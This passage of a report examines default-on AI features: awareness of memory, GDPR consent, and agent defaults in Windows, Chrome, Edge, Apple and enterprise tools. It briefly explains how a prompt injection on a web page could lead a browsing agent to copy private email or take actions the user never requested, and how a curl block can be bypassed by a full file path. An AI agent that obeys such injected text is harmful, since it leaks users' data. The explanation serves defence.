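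Most of the evidence suggests that many users don't know about these features. Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Of the ChatGPT users, 238 had at least one saved memory, and 55% of these hadn't known that the memory feature existed. Gemini had no list of memories at the time, but it could personalise answers using a person's Google search history, and 67% of the Gemini users hadn't known about that.

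The researchers chose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, so the sample doesn't represent all American users. People who take paid online surveys may also know more about software than average, and true awareness could therefore be even lower. The study ran in April and May 2025, so it doesn't measure how many people know about the version that followed in 2026.

Other, much smaller studies found similar confusion. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), 28 of 40 users were completely unaware that the chatbot used memory. *Assessing Cybersecurity Awareness of ChatGPT's New Memory Feature* surveyed mainly college students and found that many were unaware of the feature or unsure how it worked. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one person couldn't say whether ChatGPT had a memory, and an AI researcher had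 never used it.

People who know that memory exists may still not know what it holds. Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets* (2026), and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had remembered about them. Interviews can't show how common that reaction is, but they suggest that surveying people only on whether they knew about memory would overstate how many understand it.

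### Finding the setting and predicting what it does

Few people seem to look for privacy controls on their own. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people completed tasks with a chatbot whose memory switch was behind the profile icon, as in ChatGPT, and none of them looked for it. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports on a related control, which stops a company from training its models on users' chats. Only 14% of those asked said they had used it in earlier emotional conversations.

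In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a Privacy Center that explains ChatGPT's privacy controls and links to them. This should help people who are already looking for a setting, but it will do little for people who don't know the setting exists.

Asking ChatGPT isn't a reliable alternative. When Willison asked it how to opt out of the new memory, it couldn't tell him. Wang and colleagues had participants ask the chatbot whether it knew their name. Of those who had entered a name in ChatGPT's settings, 39% were told it didn't. By 2026, ChatGPT could list sources, such as an old chat or an email, below an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that influenced the answer. The memory summary may also leave things out.

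Even a well-informed user would struggle to predict how memory changes an answer, because they see only their own version. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared answers to a request for five company recommendations. Tesla appeared in 93% of answers from a model that had no information about the user, but in only 35% when people asked from their own accounts. Other differences between an ordinary account and a bare model may have contributed, but someone whose list left out Tesla couldn't tell that the bare model usually included it.

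Turning off ChatGPT's memory is easier than deleting what it has stored. One switch in the settings stops ChatGPT from using memory to personalise its answers, although OpenAI may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk cases. Past chats remain, and ChatGPT can create memories from them again if the user turns memory back on. To remove one fact completely, the user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copies in the summary, files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up, though many people could think it deletes the information.

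### What counts as consent in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't count leaving a setting alone as consent. Article 4 defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 requires a company relying on consent to be able to prove it, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

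The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard in 2019 to Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery. The lottery's entry page had a pre-ticked box that let the company place advertising cookies on the player's device. The court ruled that leaving the box ticked wasn't valid consent, because nobody could tell whether the player had agreed or hadn't noticed it. A memory setting that is on by default raises the same problem, and the awareness studies suggest that many users haven't noticed it.

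The word "specific" also makes it hard to carry consent from one feature to another. If a company asks permission to keep facts users tell it to remember, it can't safely treat their agreement as permission to build a profile from years of conversations. It would have a better case if the original request had clearly described both uses.

Default-on memory isn't automatically illegal in Europe, because consent is only one of six legal bases for using personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR. A company can instead argue that it needs the data to fulfil its contract with the user, because the user signed up for a personal assistant that remembers. That argument would be hard to make about ChatGPT, which operated for more than a year without memory and still works when memory is off.

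"Legitimate interests" is probably the more useful alternative. The company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that users' own interests and rights don't outweigh it. Users can object, but the company doesn't have to ask them first, so it keeps everyone who does nothing. That is a large advantage when most people never open the settings. Unless a regulator checks, users' protection depends on how honestly the company weighs its own interest against theirs.

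Article 9 prohibits companies from using data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of them. A company that runs a consumer chatbot would usually need explicit consent. Even a small proportion of sensitive memories, such as the 7% that Dash and colleagues found, is a legal problem for a company that hasn't asked for consent. The company could try to filter out these subjects, but filters make mistakes, and people mention their health in all sorts of conversations.

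Article 25 applies whichever legal basis the company chooses. By default, a company may use only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose, and the rule also limits how long it may keep that data. What counts as necessary depends largely on how the company defines the purpose. Last year's chats are rarely necessary to answer today's question, but almost any chat could be necessary for an assistant meant to know its user well. If companies could freely assign the broader purpose to people who hadn't asked for it, Article 25 would hardly restrict memory.

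OpenAI's European defaults in 2025 are consistent with relying on consent, but the company may also have chosen them as a precaution because of Article 25. OpenAI released the same feature as opt-in in some countries and default-on in others, so asking people first was practical.

### The lawsuit over Gemini in Gmail

American users who sue in federal court over a default setting must show that they suffered a concrete injury before the court will consider whether they consented. A case against Google failed on this requirement in July 2026.

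Two Google users filed the case in 2025 and wanted to represent everyone in a similar position. According to the legal blog Inside Class Actions, they claimed that people once had to opt in to Gemini as a "Smart" feature, and that Google later enabled it by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. One of them, Thomas Thele, said he hadn't turned the setting on or consented to the change, and that Google hadn't told him about it. National Law Review notes that the complaint listed the kinds of information Gemini could derive from his messages, such as medical and financial details, without identifying particular messages.

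Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July because the two users had not shown that Gemini harmed them, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). They described what Gemini could do with their data but gave no facts showing that it had done so. MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) reported that Wise allowed them to amend their complaint.

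Wise dismissed the case for lack of injury, so she didn't settle whether leaving a feature on amounts to consent. The ruling doesn't establish that Google's default was lawful, or even that Google changed it as the plaintiffs claimed.

Courts have a good reason to demand evidence of what a product did, since otherwise anyone could sue over what it might do. But this evidence is especially hard to get when a feature works unseen, because a person who doesn't know that an AI system has read their email can't easily identify which messages it read. The volunteers in the study by Dash and colleagues had less difficulty because they used their GDPR right to get a copy of their ChatGPT data, including a record of each saved memory. A similar record of what Gemini had read would help both sides in a case like Thele's.

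### Notices and forced choices

A company that wants people to know about a new default can notify them and switch the feature on anyway. It can also use a *forced choice*, where users can't continue until they pick an option and no option is preselected.

Small notices don't work very well. Since September 2024, ChatGPT has displayed "Memory updated" when it saves something, yet more than half of the people with saved memories in the study by Wang and colleagues didn't know about the feature. Some of them may have seen the message and forgotten it. In *Ghost of the past*, 30 of the 40 users hadn't noticed when the chatbot added to its memory. People want the chatbot's answer and have little reason to read a grey line beside it.

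A more prominent notice can lead more people to use privacy controls. The ten people who had ignored the chatbot's controls also used a version with a panel that displayed two of those controls, including the memory switch. Eight became aware of the controls or explored them, and five used at least one. Ten people are too few for a reliable percentage, and participants may pay closer attention in a study than they would at home. But the increase from zero to five suggests that people ignored the controls largely because they didn't see them.

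A forced choice gives better evidence of agreement than a default-on setting because people can't accept by doing nothing. It can still be unfair, for example if "Turn on" is a large coloured button, "Not now" is small grey text, and anyone who chooses "Not now" is asked again the next day.

Whether users agree also depends on when the company asks them. After ChatGPT users in the study by Wang and colleagues saw the memories stored about them, 91% said they would use memory in future. After they then asked the chatbot 13 questions and saw how it personalised the answers, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. The figures for Gemini users were 92% and 27%.

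Such a large drop should be interpreted with some caution. The researchers had told everyone to enable personalisation for the study, so some people may have been returning to their usual setting. The study also used thirteen set questions about subjects such as haircuts and credit cards, which may have made the personalisation seem stranger or less useful than it would in ordinary use. Still, a company that asked users only on the day of release might have recorded overwhelming support from people who would soon change their minds. It would learn more by asking again after a few weeks and showing each person some of what the assistant had remembered.

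OpenAI has data that could help measure how much it matters whether users are asked to turn a feature on or have it turned on for them. In June 2025, it prompted free users in Europe to turn on its new memory feature and turned it on automatically for free users elsewhere who already had memory on. If the share of active users with the feature on was much lower in Europe a few months later, many people elsewhere probably had it only because of the default. The comparison would be imperfect because Europeans may care more about privacy and because users can ignore a prompt, unlike a forced choice.

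But too many forced choices would produce approval fatigue. A company could require a choice only when a change lets a feature use a new kind of personal data or is hard to undo, and use a notice for other changes. Under this rule, a ChatGPT user who had memory from the beginning would have faced only about three questions about it in two and a half years, one each on saved memories, past chats and automatic updates.

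## Which agent features in operating systems and browsers are on by default?

According to Microsoft's and Google's latest documented settings, agents in Windows and Chrome act only after someone has switched them on or given them a task. Features that read, summarise or rewrite have become default-on sooner. Apple turned on its whole set of AI features for existing users three months after releasing it, and once a user accepts Chrome's assistant, it reads the open page by default.

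An agent in an operating system can reach personal files, and one in a browser can reach open pages and the accounts the user has signed in to. The operating system or browser also usually comes with the device. Someone who installs Claude Code has decided to try a coding agent, whereas most people have Windows because it was on the computer they bought.

Agents also weaken the browser protection that stops one website from reading another. Normally, a recipe page can't read the email open in the next tab, but an agent that reads both pages can carry information between them. If the recipe page contains a prompt injection, the agent might copy a private email into a public form.

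### Windows Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computers with chips designed to run AI. The computers were due on 18 June. Recall periodically takes a snapshot of the screen and analyses it on the computer, so the user can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft meant to ship Recall turned on by default, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft announces Windows 11 24H2 is still coming despite Recall controversy*.

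Recall is a memory feature and doesn't act for the user. It collects far more than ChatGPT's memory does, because it can capture bank statements and messages from other people as well as what the user types. Security researchers objected that malicious software could steal this record. Microsoft had said the snapshots were encrypted and never left the computer. Disk encryption protects the data if someone steals the laptop, but a malicious program running while the owner is logged in can often read whatever the owner can.

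Microsoft changed its plan for Recall on 7 June 2024, before any customer had received the feature. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), the company promised that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during set-up. It described the new set-up screen as giving people "a clearer choice to opt-in", which understates the change, because Recall would previously have been on for anyone who made no choice. Users would also have to enrol in Windows Hello, which can recognise a face or fingerprint, and prove they were present before Windows would decrypt their snapshots and let them search. Microsoft also encrypted the search index.

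Microsoft's decision to make Recall opt-in protected people who didn't want it. Those who turned it on still needed the encryption, because without it their records would have been too easy to steal.

Six days later, Microsoft also dropped the general release planned for 18 June. Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, members of the public who test early versions of Windows. Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall feature for Copilot+ PCs won't start public testing* reported a further delay until October. In September, Microsoft published a redesigned security architecture. According to TechPowerUp, Recall would remain opt-in and work only on computers with several hardware protections and an encrypted disk. Insiders with Snapdragon processors received the preview on 22 November, and Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024) records that those with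 AMD and Intel processors followed on 6 December. Petri's *Windows Recall and ‘Click to Do’ Preview Now Available on Copilot+ PCs* confirmed that Recall was off by default. The general release came in 2025.

Microsoft could back down easily in June 2024 because the criticism came before any ordinary customer had a Recall archive. Facebook, by contrast, had already published members' purchases when it made Beacon opt-in.

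According to the June 2024 post, an administrator could stop an employee's computer from saving snapshots but couldn't turn them on for the employee.

### Agents in Windows

Microsoft was more cautious from the start with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and works on local files. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025), Microsoft said the feature would be disabled by default. Windows Insiders outside the European Economic Area began to receive it on 17 November 2025, according to Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025).

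The agent depends on a Windows setting called "Experimental agentic features". On 26 June 2026, Microsoft's support page for the setting, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), still listed it as a preview that was off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. A parent could enable it for the whole family, which nobody could do with Recall.

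The setting lets Windows give each agent its own account and a separate desktop, called an agent workspace, where the agent can work while the user does something else. Turning it on doesn't start an agent. Microsoft calls it a security feature because Windows can then distinguish the agent's actions from the user's and limit which files the agent reaches. That is reasonable, but Copilot Actions also needs the setting to run, so turning it on still increases what AI can do on the computer.

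Agents in the workspace can get access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning on the setting gave agents permission to read and change files in them. Since a later test version, Windows has required the user's consent when an agent requests access. The user can allow it always, allow it one request at a time or refuse it permanently. The choice applies to all six folders together, so someone who grants access to sort holiday photos may also expose the tax records in Documents. By default, agents can also use any program installed for all users of the computer.

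Microsoft says it wants users to approve every request for their data and every action. The "Allow always" option departs from this goal because one approval also covers files the user hasn't created yet. Microsoft also warns that prompt injection could make an agent steal data or install malicious software, and recommends that users read about the risks before turning on the setting.

The setting doesn't control every agent on a Windows computer. Claude Code, for example, can run as an ordinary program under the user's own account.

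In October 2026, Microsoft announced that Copilot would be able to use files and other information on the PC and take actions there. T3's *Windows is getting its most significant upgrade in half a decade* reported that these functions would reach Copilot+ PCs "in the coming months". DonanımHaber's *Copilot, Windows'ta ipleri eline alıyor* described a demonstration in which Copilot gathered documents for an accountant from several folders, renamed and compressed them, and attached the file to an email, which it left as a draft.

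In an announcement reproduced on a user forum as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, Microsoft said Copilot would do these things "with your permission". That could mean a switch in the settings, one question during set-up or a prompt before each action, and these would give users very different amounts of control.

Windows Search is also gaining the ability to carry out commands. If someone types "enable airplane mode", Windows will turn it on instead of showing a web page, as it once did. DonanımHaber reported that Copilot's part in the new search would be optional at first, in certain markets. The basic commands probably don't need the same caution, because the user has asked for one specific thing, can see the result and can usually reverse it quickly.

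### Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is a collection of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs. Apple released it on 28 October 2024, and users had to turn it on. Apple changed the default in January 2025 with iOS 18.3 and the matching updates for iPads and Macs. In release notes quoted in TechRadar's *Apple's next iOS and macOS update will turn on Apple Intelligence*, Apple wrote that it would be "enabled automatically" for people who were new to iOS 18.3 or upgrading to it. Many of the features were still labelled beta.

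The update also turned on Apple Intelligence for people who already had iOS 18.1 or 18.2, according to TechRadar's *iOS 18.3 is here with a major change*. They could turn it off in the settings, but anyone who had left it off on purpose had to notice the change and opt out again. As with Windows 10 in 2016, skipping updates to avoid the change would also have meant missing security fixes. The University of Pennsylvania suggested that administrators of its computers consider restricting Apple Intelligence after the Mac update.

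The January default didn't give users a new agent. Most of these features produced text or pictures. Writing Tools rewrote a passage when the user asked, Genmoji drew new emoji, and notification summaries shortened incoming alerts. None of them could send a message or delete a file on its own. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could already follow simple commands such as setting a timer. Apple had promised a version that would act inside other apps, but postponed it in March 2025.

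Notification summaries can still cause trouble because they appear unrequested and replace an app's own words. The BBC had complained that one summary misreported its news. In the update that switched on the rest of Apple Intelligence, Apple turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicized the others. A company can evidently hold back a risky feature while making the rest of a package the default.

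### Chrome, Edge and ChatGPT's browser

Google puts an "Ask Gemini" button at the top of Chrome for eligible users, who must opt in to the assistant the first time they use it. After that, opening the assistant shares the current tab by default, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* as of 8 August 2026. This sharing is a default-on feature within an opt-in product, like the assistant in Firefox's Smart Window. Users can remove the tab from a chat or turn off automatic sharing in the settings. If the tab contains a Google document, Gemini may read the whole document through the user's account, including parts that aren't on the screen.

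Google released auto browse, Chrome's agent mode, to paying subscribers in the United States on 28 January 2026, and had extended it to subscribers in India by May. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) explains that once the user described a task, Gemini opened a tab for it and then scrolled, clicked and typed there. In April, according to Google's instructions, the task still began as soon as the user submitted it. By 27 July, Google had added an approval step, and its *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* told users to review a plan and click "Start Task" before the task began.

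Auto browse may ask the user to take over to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Google says Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before it sends a message, submits a form, changes the user's data or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health information. But Google also lists buying something without permission among the agent's possible mistakes, and makes the user responsible for such purchases.

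Gemini needs permission before it uses Google's password manager to sign in to a site, and the user can withdraw that permission later. The permission covers only signing in, and it appears not to apply when the user is already signed in. Google advises people to watch closely when the agent is working on sites that hold their financial, legal or medical information. The settings also have a switch labelled "Let Gemini browse for you", but Google's instructions don't specify whether it is on by default. If it is, an eligible user who has accepted the assistant only needs to ask for a task and approve the plan.

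In Microsoft's Edge browser, the equivalent feature, Actions, started in October 2025 as part of an optional Copilot Mode. Microsoft's *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) said users could turn the mode on or off at any time and would see when Copilot was acting. Winaero's *Copilot Actions and Copilot Journeys are now available for Microsoft Edge* reported that the new features were disabled by default. Actions was still off for most users in April 2026, according to Geek Rewind, a Windows software guide website.

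People who turned on Actions chose one of three permission levels. Under "Strict", Copilot asked before working on any website, while under "Light" it could act on most sites without asking. Under "Balanced", the recommended level, it asked only on unfamiliar sites. Users who accepted the recommendation therefore made one choice about Actions, and Microsoft made many of the later ones through its list of trusted sites, although users could add or block sites themselves.

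Microsoft retired Copilot Mode in May 2026 and built its functions into the ordinary Edge browser. Maruccia notes in *Microsoft is baking even more Copilot functionality into the Edge browser* that the company repeatedly said Copilot would act and use data "with your permission", but that critics worried about how Edge presents these permissions. Users who could once avoid most of the new functions by staying out of Copilot Mode may now have to check several settings.

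Copilot Cowork, a newer agent in Edge for Business, became generally available in November 2026. To use it, an organisation needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence with usage-based billing, and the user must let the agent visit websites. Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026) reported that the agent hands logins and payments back to the user and asks for confirmation before sensitive actions.

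OpenAI launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Anyone with a Mac could use it, but agent mode was a preview for paying customers, who had to turn it on. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* said the agent couldn't download files or install extensions, and would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching. People could also run it logged out, so that it couldn't use their accounts. According to the release notes in TechSpot's *OpenAI Atlas*, the agent was trained to ask before "many important actions".

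Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI directed people who wanted help while browsing to its ChatGPT extension for Chrome, which it upgraded in October. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reported that ChatGPT could now use the extension to send messages, fill in forms and download files, including on sites where the user had already signed in, if it had "the appropriate permissions". Atlas hadn't allowed the agent to download files. The feature is still opt-in, since users have to install the extension and select it in a chat, but OpenAI has widened its audience by making it available on every ChatGPT plan.

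### Reading and acting

The table lists features for which the maker's own pages support at least part of the entry. It leaves out Apple Intelligence because the evidence about its default setting dates from January 2025, and Apple has updated its systems many times since.

| Product | Feature | State at launch | State now | What still needs confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Recall | Planned as a default in May 2024; off when testers received it in November 2024 | Released in 2025, after Microsoft had committed to opt-in | The default in current versions of Windows |
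| Windows | Agent accounts and workspace | Off, for testers only (November 2025) | Off until an administrator turns it on (26 June 2026) | Whether Copilot's newer actions will use the same switch |
| Chrome | Gemini reading the current tab | Unclear | On once the user has accepted Gemini and opens it (8 August 2026) | The default at launch |
| Chrome | Auto browse | Began when a subscriber asked for a task (January 2026) | Begins after the subscriber approves a plan (27 July 2026) | Whether "Let Gemini browse for you" starts on |
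| Edge | Copilot Mode, including Actions | Optional (October 2025) | Mode retired in May 2026; Actions was off for most users in April | The default for Actions since May |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Agent mode | Preview that paying users could enable (October 2025) | Discontinued (9 August 2026) | What replaces it in the browser inside OpenAI's desktop app |

Features that read content generally become defaults sooner than features that act. Chrome shares a page with Gemini automatically, but Gemini uses websites for someone only after they request it and approve a plan. Apple's default-on features mostly wrote and summarised text, while Microsoft kept its Windows agent off by default. This makes sense because a user can ignore a bad summary but can't take back an email an agent has sent.

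Features that only display content can also become defaults quickly. In October 2026, Microsoft's new Copilot desktop app could open links beside a chat, but the feature was off unless an administrator enabled it, according to Topedia Blog's *In-app browser in the new Copilot desktop app* (2026). A month later, Topedia Blog's *In-app browsing in the new Copilot desktop app will be enabled* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn the feature on by default from January 2027.

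Some features that take no actions are still off by default. The clearest example is Recall, which Microsoft made opt-in because a searchable record of everything on the screen is dangerous to keep even if no agent uses it. Apple also turned off its news summaries while leaving other summaries on.

Some features that take actions are on by default. On qualifying devices, Microsoft enabled Edge's scareware blocker by default. It uses AI running on the computer to interrupt web pages that take over the screen and try to frighten people into paying. The blocker does one narrow job that benefits almost everyone. Claude Code's auto mode is a much larger exception, though the agent starts work only after the user gives it a task.

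Letting an agent read more pages by default gives attackers more opportunities for prompt injection. If the agent can only summarise, the likely result is a misleading answer. Once the user also lets it send messages or submit forms, a page it reads by default can cause it to take an action the user never requested.

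## Who sets the default when an employer provides the software?

At work, the software company usually picks the starting default, an administrator can change it for the whole organisation, and employees get the resulting setting. If the administrator does nothing, the vendor's choice can apply to thousands of people. Microsoft and GitHub both turned on AI features this way in 2026. They gave administrators about four weeks' notice and mostly kept existing refusals, but they generally took the lack of a recorded choice as agreement.

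### The chain of choice

A large company on GitHub has an "enterprise" account that contains several "organisations", perhaps one for each division. According to GitHub's *Managing availability of default models*, the enterprise's owner can turn a Copilot model on for every organisation or let each one choose. In Microsoft's SharePoint, which companies use for internal websites and shared documents, a site's owner has much less power than the administrator. The site owner can hide the Copilot button, for example, but only from the site's visitors.

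Employees come last and often can't turn the feature on or off themselves. They can usually ignore an office agent, since it runs only on request. A feature can therefore be on by default for the organisation while each employee still chooses whether to use it. But ignoring the agent protects an employee less at work than at home, because colleagues can still use it on shared documents.

### SharePoint's move from "NoSites" to "AllSites"

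Copilot in SharePoint, an agent that can organise document libraries, build sites and update files when someone describes what they want, began as an opt-in preview. On 15 May 2026, Microsoft told administrators in a Message Center notice, *MC1311968* (2026), that the agent would appear automatically from mid-June for everyone with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Administrators didn't need to do anything to receive it, though Microsoft still labelled it a preview.

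The setting behind this change had the value "NoSites", which kept the agent off everywhere. Tobias Asböck, an engineer who works with SharePoint, reported in Topedia's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* that Microsoft would change the value to "AllSites".

Microsoft promised to honour earlier opt-outs, but NoSites was both the default and the value an administrator would choose to opt out. An administrator who saw NoSites in May and was happy with it couldn't tell from the value whether Microsoft would count it as an opt-out. Asböck advised administrators to set NoSites again by hand if they had never done so, and to check the setting once the rollout began, because he didn't trust it. Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in SharePoint (preview)* confirms that the agent is on by default for licensed users and that earlier opt-outs still count. The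 page also calls NoSites "the default value", probably a leftover from the opt-in preview, which doesn't help an administrator who never touched the setting.

Opting out takes some technical work. During the preview, administrators have to type a command, and the setting, `KnowledgeAgentScope`, still uses the agent's old name, so a search for "Copilot" might not find it. They can exclude up to 100 individual sites. A company with 300 confidential sites would need another method, such as restricting each site in a way that also removes its content from company-wide search. Microsoft plans to change the controls again when the agent becomes generally available.

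The agent can read and change only what its user already could. This limit is useful only if the company has been careful about permissions, because an employee mistakenly given editing rights to a library can now reorganise it with a one-sentence instruction.

### GitHub's new models

Administrators of GitHub Copilot's business plans used to turn on each new AI model themselves. On 29 July 2026, GitHub announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) that generally available models would be on by default. Administrators had 28 days to set a different policy before the change affected their users. The rollout began on 26 August and reached all customers over the following week, according to GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026).

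Some companies test each new model before their developers can use it, because the model affects how well an agent carries out a task and which mistakes it makes. A new model isn't an autonomy feature and doesn't remove any permission prompts.

If an administrator had turned a model on or off, GitHub kept that setting. The change affected models that nobody had configured. Under the old default these stayed off, so a company that wanted its security team to review each model first could leave new ones alone until the review was finished. Its settings would look the same as those of a company whose administrator had never opened the settings page.

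GitHub first said it would relabel these models from "unconfigured" to "inherits default", but in August it used "Delegate to default policy" instead. That label implies that an administrator who did nothing chose to hand over the decision. GitHub seems to recognise the problem and is considering removing the label and requiring administrators to set the policy themselves, so that each policy reflects "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one".

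The default doesn't cover every model. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* lists the exceptions, which include previews, open-weight models (whose makers publish the files needed to run them) and models outside GitHub's data retention agreement, such as Claude Fable 5. These stay off until an administrator turns them on. GitHub was therefore more cautious than Microsoft with SharePoint, where the default applied to a preview. But GitHub's policy also covers future models, so an administrator who is happy with today's list and leaves the policy on accepts next year's models too, unless someone follows the announcements and turns them off one by one.

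### Agent mode and Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365

On 22 April 2026, Microsoft made agent mode generally available in Word, Excel and PowerPoint as "the default experience" for customers with a Microsoft 365 Copilot or Premium subscription. Copilot could now make a series of changes directly in a document instead of only suggesting them. Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) supported the change with a month of usage data. Attempts per user per week had risen by 52% in Word, 67% in Excel and 11% in PowerPoint, and the rate of thumbs-up ratings had risen in all three. The ratings suggest that people liked the new version. The rise in attempts is harder to interpret, because people also try again when the first result is wrong. Microsoft gave no figures on how often the agent damaged a document.

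Administrators who wanted to limit agent mode didn't always get a dedicated setting. When Microsoft planned to extend agent mode to employees without a Copilot licence, it told administrators in *MC1187671* (2025) that they could manage Copilot Chat in these programs through a setting called "Pin Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat". Administrators looking for a way to stop an agent from editing spreadsheets might not recognise the setting from its name.

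In Europe, the complaints were about which company's AI model Copilot used. Copilot can use models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but Microsoft processes data for Anthropic's models outside its EU Data Boundary, a commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. For this reason, when Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models for most business customers in January 2026, it left them off in the EU, the UK and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association. European customers who had opted in under Anthropic's own terms had to opt in again, which was right because they had agreed to a different contract.

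Three months later, Microsoft added a second setting for European customers, which covered Anthropic's models in Excel and PowerPoint and was on by default. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, a copy of Microsoft's notice, says the setting would take effect on 4 May for organisations that hadn't enabled the general setting. An administrator who had deliberately left Anthropic's models off in January therefore had to turn off the second setting to keep them out of Excel and PowerPoint.

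In *MC1269241*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, Emiliabergstrom (2026) described trying to opt out of Anthropic's models as an administrator. They wrote on 23 April that after they unticked the box, the "Save" button stayed grey unless they also accepted the terms of use. They saw no reason to accept the terms of a service they were refusing. Another participant, who holds Microsoft's MVP award for independent experts, replied that this did seem to be the case. A single thread can't show how many organisations had this problem or how long it lasted. But if the form worked as they described, Microsoft's records would show that an organisation that had refused Anthropic's models had accepted the terms for them.

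Microsoft's documentation doesn't make fully clear which customers got which default. According to Microsoft, the second setting is on by default for European tenants created after 25 March 2026, while administrators of older tenants should check the Message Center. Everywan's *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, an analysis by an IT services firm, notes that two neighbouring companies with the same plan could have different defaults because one signed up in February and the other in April. Microsoft's page also says that Anthropic's models aren't available unless the general setting is on. If that is literally true, the second setting did nothing for the customers it was meant for. Everywan noticed this too, and sensibly did not claim that European companies' documents were already leaving Europe.

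On 30 April 2026, Microsoft told European customers in *MC1296489* that Anthropic's models would be off by default when people edited Word documents. This added to the confusion, because an administrator could read every notice correctly and still have to check the settings to find out what was turned on for employees.

### What protects an organisation

Advance notice is the most common protection, and about a month is enough for an administrator who reads it. But administrators receive many notices. Jain (2026), in *5 Copilot Updates IT Admins Need to Know This Quarter*, counted hundreds of Message Center updates in one quarter, including dozens about Copilot. Microsoft also edits notices after publishing them. An archive of Microsoft's *MC1315219* (2026), a notice about another SharePoint change, lists two revisions in five weeks. According to the archive, Microsoft shows only the latest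 version, so an administrator who read the original may not know that it has changed.

Organisations can also rely on vendors to keep their earlier refusals, as Microsoft promised to do in SharePoint and GitHub did with its models. But a refusal applies only to what the vendor thinks it covers. Until December 2025, an administrator who disabled Copilot's agents also disabled two of Microsoft's own, Researcher and Analyst. In *MC1185442* (2025), Microsoft reclassified them as part of Copilot's core and made them available to all employees with a licence, even where agents were disabled. Microsoft said customers had asked for this. Administrators could still block the two agents, but those who had already disabled agents had to block these two separately to keep them off.

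A lock gives administrators more control, because employees can't undo it. GitHub's lock on auto-approval in VS Code also covers Copilot's command-line program, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*. GitHub applies the lock to everyone who has a licence through their employer, which protects the employer even from developers who would willingly approve everything.

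Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization* describes a broader system called managed settings. These override a developer's own configuration and control which commands, tools and network addresses the agent can use. A company can set different policies for different groups, so it could keep strict prompts for people who work on its payment system and loosen them for people who build prototypes. It could presumably also start every developer in auto mode. How well the restrictions work depends on how carefully administrators write them. Anthropic warns that a rule against `curl`, a common command for sending data over the internet, doesn't block the program when the agent calls it by its full file path. To close that gap, a company needs a sandbox that restricts network access.

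Some vendors give large customers more time, as Anthropic did with auto mode, or a more cautious default. In April 2026, Microsoft varied the default by type of customer for *flex routing*, which lets it process European customers' Copilot requests in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand is high. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*, by the licensing consultancy schneider.im, reports that the setting was on by default, but that Microsoft said large businesses, schools and public bodies might have to opt in. These organisations often have strict legal duties and staff to deal with them. Small firms were more likely to get the permissive default, even though they are less likely to have anyone reading the Message Center.

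### When nobody at the company has decided

An opt-in default also lets an inattentive administrator decide for thousands of people. If every new feature needed approval, some useful ones would stay off for months because nobody got round to them, and the employees who wanted them wouldn't have been asked either. GitHub's policy replaces a long series of small decisions with one. Everywan similarly notes that switching off Anthropic's models can remove features people use every day, and that administrators rarely measure this loss.

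Central defaults may also make staff less likely to use tools the company doesn't manage. A developer whose employer offers only last year's model might paste company code into a personal account, where the employer has no contract and no records. This is plausible, but neither GitHub nor Microsoft offered evidence of it when announcing these changes. The argument supports giving employees a good approved tool quickly. It is weaker for adding Anthropic's models to Copilot, because employees who already had OpenAI's models there had less reason to go elsewhere.

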